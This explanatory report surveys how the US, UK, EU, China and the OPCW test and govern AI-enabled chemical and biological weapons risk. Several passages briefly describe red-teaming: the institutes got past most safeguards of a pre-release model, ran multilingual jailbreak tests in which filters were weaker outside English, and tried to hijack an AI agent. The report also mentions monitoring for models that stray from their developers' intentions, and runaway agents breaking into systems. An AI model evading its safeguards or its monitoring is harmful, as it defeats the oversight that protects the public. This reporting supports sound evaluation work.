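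Even CAISI's limited publishing has become uncertain. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop issuing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The halt was not complete, since the GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre no longer published its research.

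### CAISI's mandate and partners

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's new name in June 2025, he said that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. CAISI kept its chemical and biological testing under its new mandate, which was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate also included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, an unusual task for a testing body.

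CAISI has few weapons specialists, so it borrows them from other agencies. In November 2024 its predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which MeriTalk reported would cover chemical and biological security among other fields. The founding members included the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members help design and run tests, and CAISI passes the findings on to agencies that can use them. The State Department, which represents the United States in the chemical and biological weapons treaties, is not on NIST's March 2026 list of members.

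Testers get access to the models through agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. All five agreements are voluntary, and they cover most of the leading American developers but not Meta, which has released some of the most widely used open-weight models.

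Outside experts can contribute separately through the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which NIST restarted in May 2026 within its AI Consortium. The consortium, formerly called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, has more than 280 member organisations. The task group is meant to share new ways of measuring AI that are relevant to chemical and biological security. It could help correct the shortage of chemical tests, but its role does not give it access to unreleased models, and it has no authority over developers.

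CAISI also inherited NIST AI 800-1, a guide for developers on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The voluntary guide recommends that developers work out in advance how someone might misuse a model, measure that risk against what people can already do without the model, and have protections ready before release. The second draft added advice specific to chemical and biological misuse. NIST appears never to have finalized the guide. Its March 2026 overview of its evaluation guidance covers the next three documents in the series but leaves out 800-1.

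NIST's website now calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", on the grounds that the new term better captures what the technology can do (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order almost certainly prompted the name change. By 12 October, both UK AISI and a Reuters story carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, were using the new name. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes biosecurity and chemical weapons.

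### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can require access to the model and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

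A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Every signatory must assess four kinds of systemic risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must consider whether a model would make such weapons easier to build or use, or increase the harm an attacker could do. They report their findings to the AI Office and must normally bring in outside evaluators. Most leading Western developers signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

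These powers have limits. The AI Office starts with documents that the developers write, and a legal right to test a model is of little use without people who know how to test for chemical and biological dangers. The Act applies to models on the European market, so the office has less power over a model that a developer keeps out of Europe or uses only inside the company. The enforcement powers are four months old, and it is too early to know whether the Commission will use them against a large American company.

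### The dispute over voluntary access

Critics of the American and British approach say an institute cannot be a real check on companies whose cooperation it needs. A company can shorten the testing period, withhold a version of the model, or end the arrangement after an unwelcome result. An institute that wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to criticize the current one less harshly. Companies' growing use of private evaluators raises a similar worry because, as AP points out, companies can limit those evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

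American policy has reinforced the principle that testing is voluntary. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The invitation applies only to models that the director of the National Security Agency judges to have advanced computer-attack abilities, so it would not cover a model that was outstanding in virology but unremarkable at hacking.

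The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, names biosecurity and chemical threats. It asks companies to monitor their models and commission independent assessments, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). OpenAI cited the accord in November when it gave four outside groups deep access to its systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the groups are examining whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether monitoring would catch models that do not. None of the four is assigned to test for chemical or biological weapons risks.

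Defenders of voluntary access can point out that companies have given CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and have let UK AISI study how their filters work. A regulator might struggle to obtain as much, because a company that fears a fine will consult its lawyers before answering questions. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to develop good practice with the industry. The institutes can also test open-weight models and released chatbots even if the developer objects.

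OpenAI has asked the US government to give CAISI more money and responsibility, which suggests that at least one large developer values outside testing. The request also supports the critics' case, because companies may prefer a technically skilled examiner that has no power to delay anything. The Wall Street Journal's story in Hindustan Times cites AI analysts who said the June order could complicate release plans if companies worry that national-security officials might judge their models risky and delay them.

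The institutes' dependence on government is a separate problem. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director for months. In the autumn of 2026 officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts in such institutions, while other critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Supporters reply that a centre closer to the president might gain influence and money. Both sides could be right, since an institute can have more influence inside government and still tell the public less.

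The record so far partly supports the criticism. Voluntary access has worked well for finding faults that companies were willing to repair. Outsiders have not seen it work when a finding would require a company to give up a major release, which is when a government would most need it. Legal powers like the EU's would help in such cases if the office holding them had specialists as good as those the institutes now borrow from weapons laboratories and health agencies.

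## How do the institutes cooperate, and which countries are outside?

A model released in one country is soon available in most others, and few governments can hire enough virologists, chemists and machine-learning engineers to test it alone. In November 2024, ten members founded a network to share the work: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) in December 2025. It has no founding treaty and cannot oblige a member to test a model or share a result. China, Russia, India and all Latin American countries are outside it.

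### Three joint tests, none on weapons

Members ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. None dealt with chemical or biological weapons, and the Network does not seem to have announced one on the subject since.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The institutes tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to add claims not found in a supplied text. They mainly wanted to learn how much the scores depend on how each institute sets up a test.

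In the second exercise, early in 2025, members sent harmful requests to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The requests concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and some were jailbreaks. The models' safeguards were somewhat less reliable in languages other than English, and the software that marked the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The participants focused on methodological problems and drew few conclusions about the models.

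Starting with fraud and privacy is practical because institutes can test those subjects with public questions, whereas a joint weapons test would require ten governments to protect the same secret questions. The language results still matter for weapons, because a filter that blocks a question about a toxin in English may let it through in another language.

### What the American and British institutes shared

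Two members, the United States and Britain, had already cooperated more closely. In April 2024 their governments agreed to develop tests together, and late that year their institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the two then published joint reports.

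In the Claude tests, the model did better on biological research questions when it could use standard bioinformatics software, so testing the model alone would have understated what it could do. The institutes also got past most of the built-in safeguards they attacked. They found o1 largely comparable to earlier models, though somewhat better at hacking challenges that involve cryptography. Neither report treated chemistry as a separate field. The institutes called their findings preliminary and did not say whether either model was safe to release.

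The two institutes seem not to have published another joint report on an unreleased model, but they have sometimes divided the work. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT agent while UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. That month the two governments signed a technology agreement that promised staff exchanges and joint work on measurement, but the US government suspended it in December. Dividing the work saves money and time, but a second government no longer repeats the first one's biological tests, at least in public, and so may not catch its mistakes.

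### What the members agree about testing

The Network has since concentrated on how to run tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, and report the uncertainty with the score. They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should also check for faults (for example, by reading transcripts), report each test separately, write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them, and consider different languages and cultures.

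Tests of whether a model can help someone make weapons can give very different results depending on whether they measure its best or its ordinary performance. A state programme has engineers who can get the most out of a model, while a novice will probably use it without modification. An institute that reports one figure without saying which kind of user it represents could lead its government to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

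The members left open what evaluators should share, although tests are harder to repeat when the questions are secret. They also did not settle how to spend limited money and staff, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole system, meaning a model together with its tools and filters. Nor did they decide whether evaluators should use a "risk model", an account of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm. Some participants noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. A general mathematics benchmark does not, but a virology score is weak evidence about weapons risk unless the tester can explain which step of an attack the knowledge would make easier.

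In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's abilities, and record useful logs. Three institutes also addressed questions left open in February. France's institute recommended starting with the decision a test is meant to inform, and running light tests first to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's discussed how to build realistic environments for testing whole systems. Canada's argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

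The Canadian proposal is sensible, but it does not solve the hardest part of cooperation. If an institute publishes its method and withholds its questions, outsiders can judge the design but cannot check the score. Other institutes could check it if they had a secure way to exchange the questions, but the Network has not announced one. The Network's guidance also deals mainly with automated tests. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies reveal more about weapons risk, but they are harder to standardise because their results depend heavily on who takes part. The members plan to work on agents next.

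### The change of name

In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the new name reflected the group's priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "the foundation of progress", and the announcement linked public trust to wider use of AI but did not mention weapons.

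One reading is that the members retreated from safety. The United States had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, and its account of the Network is openly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A group with that purpose might avoid findings that embarrass American companies.

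On the other reading, the members narrowed the Network's work to what they could agree on. They include a regulator (the EU), a government hostile to new AI rules (the United States), and countries with few specialists. They can agree on how to report a margin of error, but probably not on how dangerous a model is or what to do about it. Better measurement also improves tests for dangerous abilities.

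The second reading fits the record better for chemical and biological risk. The Network ran no joint weapons tests while it had "safety" in its name, so the renaming did not end any. The two institutes that had shared biological findings did so under their own arrangement. The new name may still matter, because a member that proposes a joint biological test will now have to argue that the test belongs in a group devoted to measurement.

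### China's institutes

China has no single counterpart to CAISI or UK AISI. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together universities, state research bodies and laboratories. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it seems to have mainly represented its members abroad while they continued to do the testing.

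One of those members, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has published tests on this risk. In July 2025 it assessed Chinese and foreign models against two kinds of threshold, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. Its researchers found no model that had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most of the models had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. They called for more detailed study of how an attacker might use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic used similar precautionary reasoning in 2025.

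China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and does not require developers to run any particular test for weapons risks. The OPCW has held a workshop on AI in Shanghai. China generally prefers forums open to every government, such as the United Nations dialogue on AI, to groups of invited countries like the Network.

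### The official US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. They resumed talks in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

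The leaders discussed AI again in November, when they met in Shenzhen around a regional summit. President Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of them or of when the two sides would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

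Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next formal session of the US-China AI dialogue, a separate event, for 27 November. The report names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the first session. It is not clear from public reports whether the November session took place.

Bessent had expected the talks to cover work similar to the institutes'. He said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would presumably need specialists from CAISI and the Chinese laboratories to discuss biological testing, which finance officials do not do.

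The purpose of the incident channel is also vague. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, describes a case where runaway AI agents break into sensitive systems and one government must assure the other that it did not order an attack. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions before the November talks in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. It proposed that the two sides first define a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Its main example was a model that escapes control, and it did not mention biology.

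A biological warning would work differently from a warning about a computer attack. If an institute found that a newly released open-weight model gave reliable help with a dangerous pathogen, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. A government that received the warning could still alert its DNA suppliers and police. But the warning might itself be an information hazard, because a rival government would learn from it where to find such help. The two sides would therefore need to agree beforehand how much detail to send and who may read it.

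### Unofficial talks on AI and biology

Researchers and former officials have been able to discuss biology in more detail than governments have in public. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists who met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the BWC or CWC.

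A second group produced a longer list of proposals. INHR, a non-profit based in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, run a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, mostly about military AI. A working group on biology began in May 2024 and later met in Geneva, Shanghai and elsewhere. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 proposals. Supporters include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India. Russia and India are outside the Network, so its own documents lack support from institutions in those countries.

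Under the more specific proposals, governments should be able to red-team both general-purpose and biological models. They should avoid laboratory checks that could create a dangerous organism, using safe substitute experiments where necessary. They should also test models together with the robots and software that people connect them to, and consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Each government should name an official technical contact for other governments on AI and biology, which would help answer Wu's question about who picks up the phone.

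The endorsements carry limited weight because the participants acted as individuals, the recommendations do not necessarily reflect all their views, and those on the most contentious matters are only for governments to "consider" or "explore" action. The text barely covers chemistry. The section on international cooperation has "chem-bio threats" in its heading, but its four proposals concern biology or AI security in general.

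### Could rivals agree on biological misuse?

In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the biological risks from open-source models "belong to no individual state but pose risks to all". He wants the United States to build an intelligence capability to watch for people collaborating on harmful biological models, and to leave open the option of exchanging its findings with China. He also proposes common standards for screening private laboratories' work on dangerous agents.

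Both countries have an interest in preventing biological misuse by private groups. Both belong to the BWC, an epidemic that a terrorist started in one could reach the other within days, and neither government gains by helping such a person. In this respect, the subject is easier than military AI, where each side fears giving up an advantage. The countries have less reason to cooperate on chemical misuse, because a chemical attack usually harms people nearby, although they can already discuss it at the OPCW.

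Goldsmith's proposals also show where agreement would become difficult. Intelligence agencies rarely share a warning with a rival if it could reveal how they obtained it. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models that create the risk, and CAISI has published critical assessments of several. Beijing could see an American proposal to restrict these models as an attempt to hold back competitors, even if the biological concern were sincere. The two governments have also accused each other of suspicious biological research, so talks would probably stall if they moved from terrorists to state laboratories.

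Trump appears to favour a narrow bilateral arrangement with China. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules, but VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

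The most plausible first steps are therefore small and would not require either side to open its laboratories or hand over a model. The Chinese and American governments could name technical contacts, include serious biological assistance in their definition of an incident, and compare how they test for it without sharing the questions. Specialists from both countries have already shown in unofficial talks that they can support most of this, but their governments have not yet included biological misuse in a published agreement on AI.

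## What is the OPCW doing about AI?

China, India and Russia are outside the Network, but all three belong to the OPCW, as does the United States. The OPCW can therefore raise AI and chemical weapons with governments that do not test models together. Its scientific advisers have followed AI for more than a decade, and in March 2026 the OPCW published a report with 16 recommendations. About half concern how the organisation could itself use AI, and the rest deal mainly with monitoring the technology, reaching the companies that develop it and training member states. By late November the OPCW was short a quarter of its annual budget, which puts much of this programme in doubt.

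### From early notices to a working group

According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of its Temporary Working Group on AI, the Scientific Advisory Board began in 2012 by telling member states that databases of chemicals were growing and that researchers were sharing them worldwide. It discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and gave the subject a section in a 2018 report. In 2023, after another workshop, it advised the OPCW to consider the opportunities of AI in chemistry as well as the risks.

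The OPCW did much more about AI once chatbots became popular. In April 2024 it met outside experts, including some from IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture, according to AiXist (2025), a consortium of non-governmental organisations. Two months later Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told a conference in Berlin that AI posed a "high risk" that nobody could neutralise completely (Stickings, *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*, 2024). In October Hong Li, another OPCW official, said that chatbots might make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions (Defense News, *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix*, 2024).

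That month Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. Many participants were as interested in using AI as in guarding against it. The OPCW (2025) says its earlier talks focused on how AI could help its own work, while the conference stressed access to the benefits for every region. The AI Research Challenge, which Britain supported, also invited researchers to propose uses of AI for the OPCW. At a workshop in Shanghai in June 2025, Arias spoke of safer and more efficient chemical production but warned of misuse by non-state actors, according to DGE Europe's *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*.

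Arias set up the working group on the board's recommendation, and its mandate ran from January to December 2025. Defense News reported that the OPCW had planned for two years. The group's 15 members came from 14 countries and worked in universities, industry and the armed forces. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a member of the board, chaired the group. The members met twice in the Netherlands, once in Shanghai and regularly online, and heard 26 presentations. They divided the technical work among four subgroups but agreed on the recommendations by consensus. The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities.

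*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, describes the group's analysis as "policy-neutral", meaning it left political questions to the Director-General and the member states. This probably made consensus easier, but it also left some of the hardest questions open, such as who should see sensitive results.

### What the group found about chemistry

Chemists often plan a synthesis by working backwards from the molecule they want to simpler ingredients, a method called retrosynthesis. Software trained on records of past reactions can now propose whole routes. The working group concluded that such tools save time and lower the technical barriers to planning, for weapons as well as medicines. Some vendors offer them online with little or no check on who the user is. Open-source versions run on the user's own computer.

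This conclusion is based on published reviews and the 2022 search for toxic molecules, not on trials in which people did laboratory work. It is therefore reasonable to believe that AI speeds up planning, but no one has published a measurement of how much closer this brings an attacker to a usable weapon.

Automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical skill. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out instructions that a customer sends over the internet. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses each result to choose the next experiment. A RAND study that the group cites identified 15 organisations with cloud laboratories.

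Someone who combined design software with a remote laboratory could, in principle, obtain a complex molecule without handling its ingredients or buying equipment. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. The OPCW's experts treat this as a trend to monitor, because automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. Remote laboratories also create an obstacle for attackers, because a provider can check its customers, keep records and refuse a job.

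Other models predict the properties of chemicals that nobody has made, including their toxicity and their spectra, the instrument readings chemists use to identify a substance. Predicted toxicity can help a drug company discard a dangerous compound or help a weapons programme find one. Predicted spectra are more clearly useful to inspectors, because they could help a laboratory recognise an agent it has no reference sample of. The group wants the OPCW to consult its Designated Laboratories about such models and to make sure someone independent verifies the developers' claims.

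### Processing declarations

The group's most practical proposal concerns the declarations that about 90 states send the OPCW about their chemicals and facilities. These can be in any of six languages and range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of the states use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and staff must enter that information by hand. As a result, the OPCW lacks a full set of machine-readable records in which to look for trends and inconsistencies. One common inconsistency is a transfer discrepancy, where one state's declared exports of a listed chemical do not match another's declared imports.

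The working group followed the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has begun using language models to process states' nuclear reports. The IAEA runs them on computers with no connection to outside networks. The software preserves each report exactly as the state submitted it, including any mistakes, and people make all the decisions that matter for verification. The group recommends the same rules for the OPCW, starting with a pilot on a few declarations.

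These precautions are necessary because the same compound can have different names in different languages, and a bad translation could make an honest state look like a cheat. The declarations also contain confidential information, which a badly protected model could leak.

Such a system would help staff find errors and contradictions in states' declarations. It could not by itself reveal an undeclared weapons programme, and it would do nothing about a private person who asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. The proposal would usefully improve the OPCW's existing work but do little to address the new risks from AI.

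### What the recommendations would require

Some of the recommendations need little more than staff time. The group wants the OPCW to keep assessing AI through internal reviews, expert meetings or small groups of the advisory board, and to study automated laboratories with the people who build them. The OPCW has made a start with an AI-supported platform, in place at its technology centre since 2025, that scans scientific publications, patents and news, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

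The staff would also keep a list of vendors that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools the public can use without an identity check. They would tell these vendors about the CWC and encourage them to adopt safeguards. The group's examples are identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous abilities before release.

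The OPCW cannot make vendors do any of this. A company that sells to pharmaceutical firms may well agree, since its customers already expect to identify themselves. A volunteer project that gives its software away has no comparable way to screen users. The list could still help National Authorities see which vendors operate in their countries and need regulation. But the OPCW would have to be careful about publishing it, because it would also help someone looking for a tool without checks.

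The group suggests that the OPCW partner with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. It acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thinks the organisation could contribute to certification standards for chemical tools. The group cites UK AISI as an example of work on AI security but gives no specific plan for cooperation. It also asks the OPCW to draw up a list of signs of misuse that national authorities could look for.

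More ambitious proposals depend on new staff. The group recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers, giving five to ten of the OPCW's own specialists advanced training in overseeing AI, and teaching everyone else the basics. These staff would build or buy the declarations system, a secure internal chatbot, and simulations in which inspectors could practise for dangerous situations. Without their expertise, the OPCW would have to trust suppliers' claims about products that handle confidential information. The group warns that similar systems elsewhere needed a large initial investment.

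Member states would have to provide much of the training. Since 2002 the OPCW has run a programme that now pairs advanced laboratories with less experienced ones. The working group wants a similar arrangement for AI, with countries strong in AI offering their partners courses, technical help and access to software. For states that cannot afford the full programme, the group gives priority to managing data properly and recognising misuse. These priorities are sensible because a National Authority with no knowledge of AI would struggle to advise its government on what to regulate.

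### Using AI to look for gaps in the schedules

The OPCW's working group says that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. It recommends that the OPCW explore using AI design tools to map these chemicals and predict their properties. The tools could also look for ways to make known agents from ingredients that are not on the CWC's schedules. The general purpose criterion already bans using any of these chemicals as weapons, so the gaps are only in monitoring.

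A recent case shows that such gaps matter. In February 2026 five European governments announced that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin that is not on any schedule. Arias replied that the CWC still covers such a poisoning. Scientists discovered epibatidine decades ago without AI, so a search for gaps should include substances already in the scientific literature as well as new structures proposed by software.

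A good map could give inspectors and laboratories an early warning. Laboratories could prepare to identify an unlisted agent before anyone used it, and member states could consider listing a family of chemicals before an attack. They listed the Novichoks only after one.

The search would also produce many false alarms. Its toxicity figures would be predictions, and staff could confirm one only by making and testing the chemical. Even where the CWC allows this, making a new poison is a poor way to reduce danger. Without confirmation, staff would have thousands of candidates and little reason to prioritize one over another. They could narrow the list by identifying which chemicals are easiest to make, but that would be the most dangerous information the search produced.

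The results could be an information hazard, because a government that planned to cheat, or a well-equipped group, would benefit from a list of lethal chemicals that inspectors do not track, especially one with routes that avoid controlled ingredients. For the declarations system and the chatbot, the working group calls for isolated computers, encryption, strict access limits and a record of who has seen each file. It also warns that thieves could copy a model and extract sensitive data from it. The OPCW could apply all these protections to a map of unlisted chemicals, but the recommendation on mapping itself includes no rules on who may see the results or whether to publish them.

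The OPCW would find it hard to keep the map secret. Between the Executive Council's October 2025 and March 2026 sessions, it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and at least one advanced attempt to break into its systems. Some of its member states also accuse others of using chemical weapons. Giving the map to every member might therefore inform a future violator, but withholding it would mean asking governments to change the schedules on evidence they could not examine. Even if the map stayed secret, any change to the schedules would be public.

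Supporters of the search can argue convincingly that its raw output, most of which may be useless, poses little hazard, because similar software is already available and a capable state could run its own search. The argument is weaker for a list that OPCW specialists have checked and ranked, since that would save an attacker much of the difficult work.

The OPCW could limit the danger by giving each recipient only the results it needs. Laboratories need predicted spectra, and National Authorities need to know which ingredients deserve attention, but neither normally needs a complete route to an agent. The OPCW could also first test whether software given only older data would have identified chemicals that members later added to the schedules. If the software failed, the OPCW would have little reason to create a hazardous map.

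### The response since March 2026

Director-General Arias told the Executive Council on 10 March that the AI report was available to members, but that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt it before he could endorse it. The board's next session was due in May, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). After the board's April 2025 session, Arias published a written response for member states to use in their discussions. There seems to be no similar public response to the AI report. Arias left office in July 2026, and the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior succeeded him.

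European governments on the Council were enthusiastic. Germany welcomed the recommendations and asked for concrete steps in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (Korczynski, 2026). It also welcomed the creation of a post for an AI adviser, although it is not clear from public documents whether anyone has filled it. The European Union praised the work on risks and opportunities in *Statement of the European Union*, which Attas (2026) delivered on behalf of its members.

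India (2026) only took note of the recommendations. It asked for consultations among member states, continued human oversight, and a study of what the changes would cost and how they would affect the OPCW's priorities. These requests were reasonable, since the working group had been asked for scientific advice, not a budget, but they made quick approval less likely because the OPCW tries to make important decisions by consensus.

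The OPCW has continued its training. In its 2026 report to the United Nations, it says it devoted several courses to new technologies and AI and held its first joint training activity with the BWC's Implementation Support Unit. The joint activity is a modest step, but it brings together two bodies whose treaties both cover toxins.

Larger changes may have to wait for the 2028 Review Conference, which is held about every five years. At the Council's October session, Britain said that states must update verification to keep up with technology, including through that conference, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. A proposal that missed the 2028 meeting could still go to an annual conference, but the review conference is the main occasion for a broad review.

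The annual Conference of the States Parties met from 23 to 27 November 2026. Its agenda included changes to the programme and budget for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Most of the news from the meeting was about money, and there seems to be no public record of a decision on the working group's recommendations.

### The budget crisis

On the first day Dallafior told members that the OPCW was in a "precarious situation", with a quarter of its €83 million annual budget missing. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, a Reuters story, attributes the gap largely to the United States. Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, told Reuters that by October the country had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for 2026. If it paid nothing after that, it still owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the roughly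 €20 million total shortfall reported in TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*.

The US State Department declined to discuss specific payments. It said it wanted the OPCW to fulfil its mission and use its budget as efficiently as possible, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*.

Late payments had already forced the OPCW to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025, and Dallafior told the conference that it had now exhausted an €8 million reserve. She ordered every division to pause operational activities from 1 December and revise its plans for 2027. She said planned operations would also stop from 1 January if the arrears did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*.

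El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* reports that Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but that both gifts are for particular purposes, such as training and the mission in Syria, and do not cover the shortfall in the general budget.

The December pause explicitly includes capacity-building, even where voluntary contributions pay part of the cost, so courses on recognising AI misuse and the proposed pairing of states are at risk. Dallafior's reported remarks did not mention AI posts, but the OPCW is unlikely to recruit data scientists when it may have to halt its operations in January and private companies can usually pay them more. The declarations system is easier to justify financially because it would eventually save staff time. However, it would first need money and experienced staff, and both are needed more urgently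 for destroying chemical weapons in Syria.

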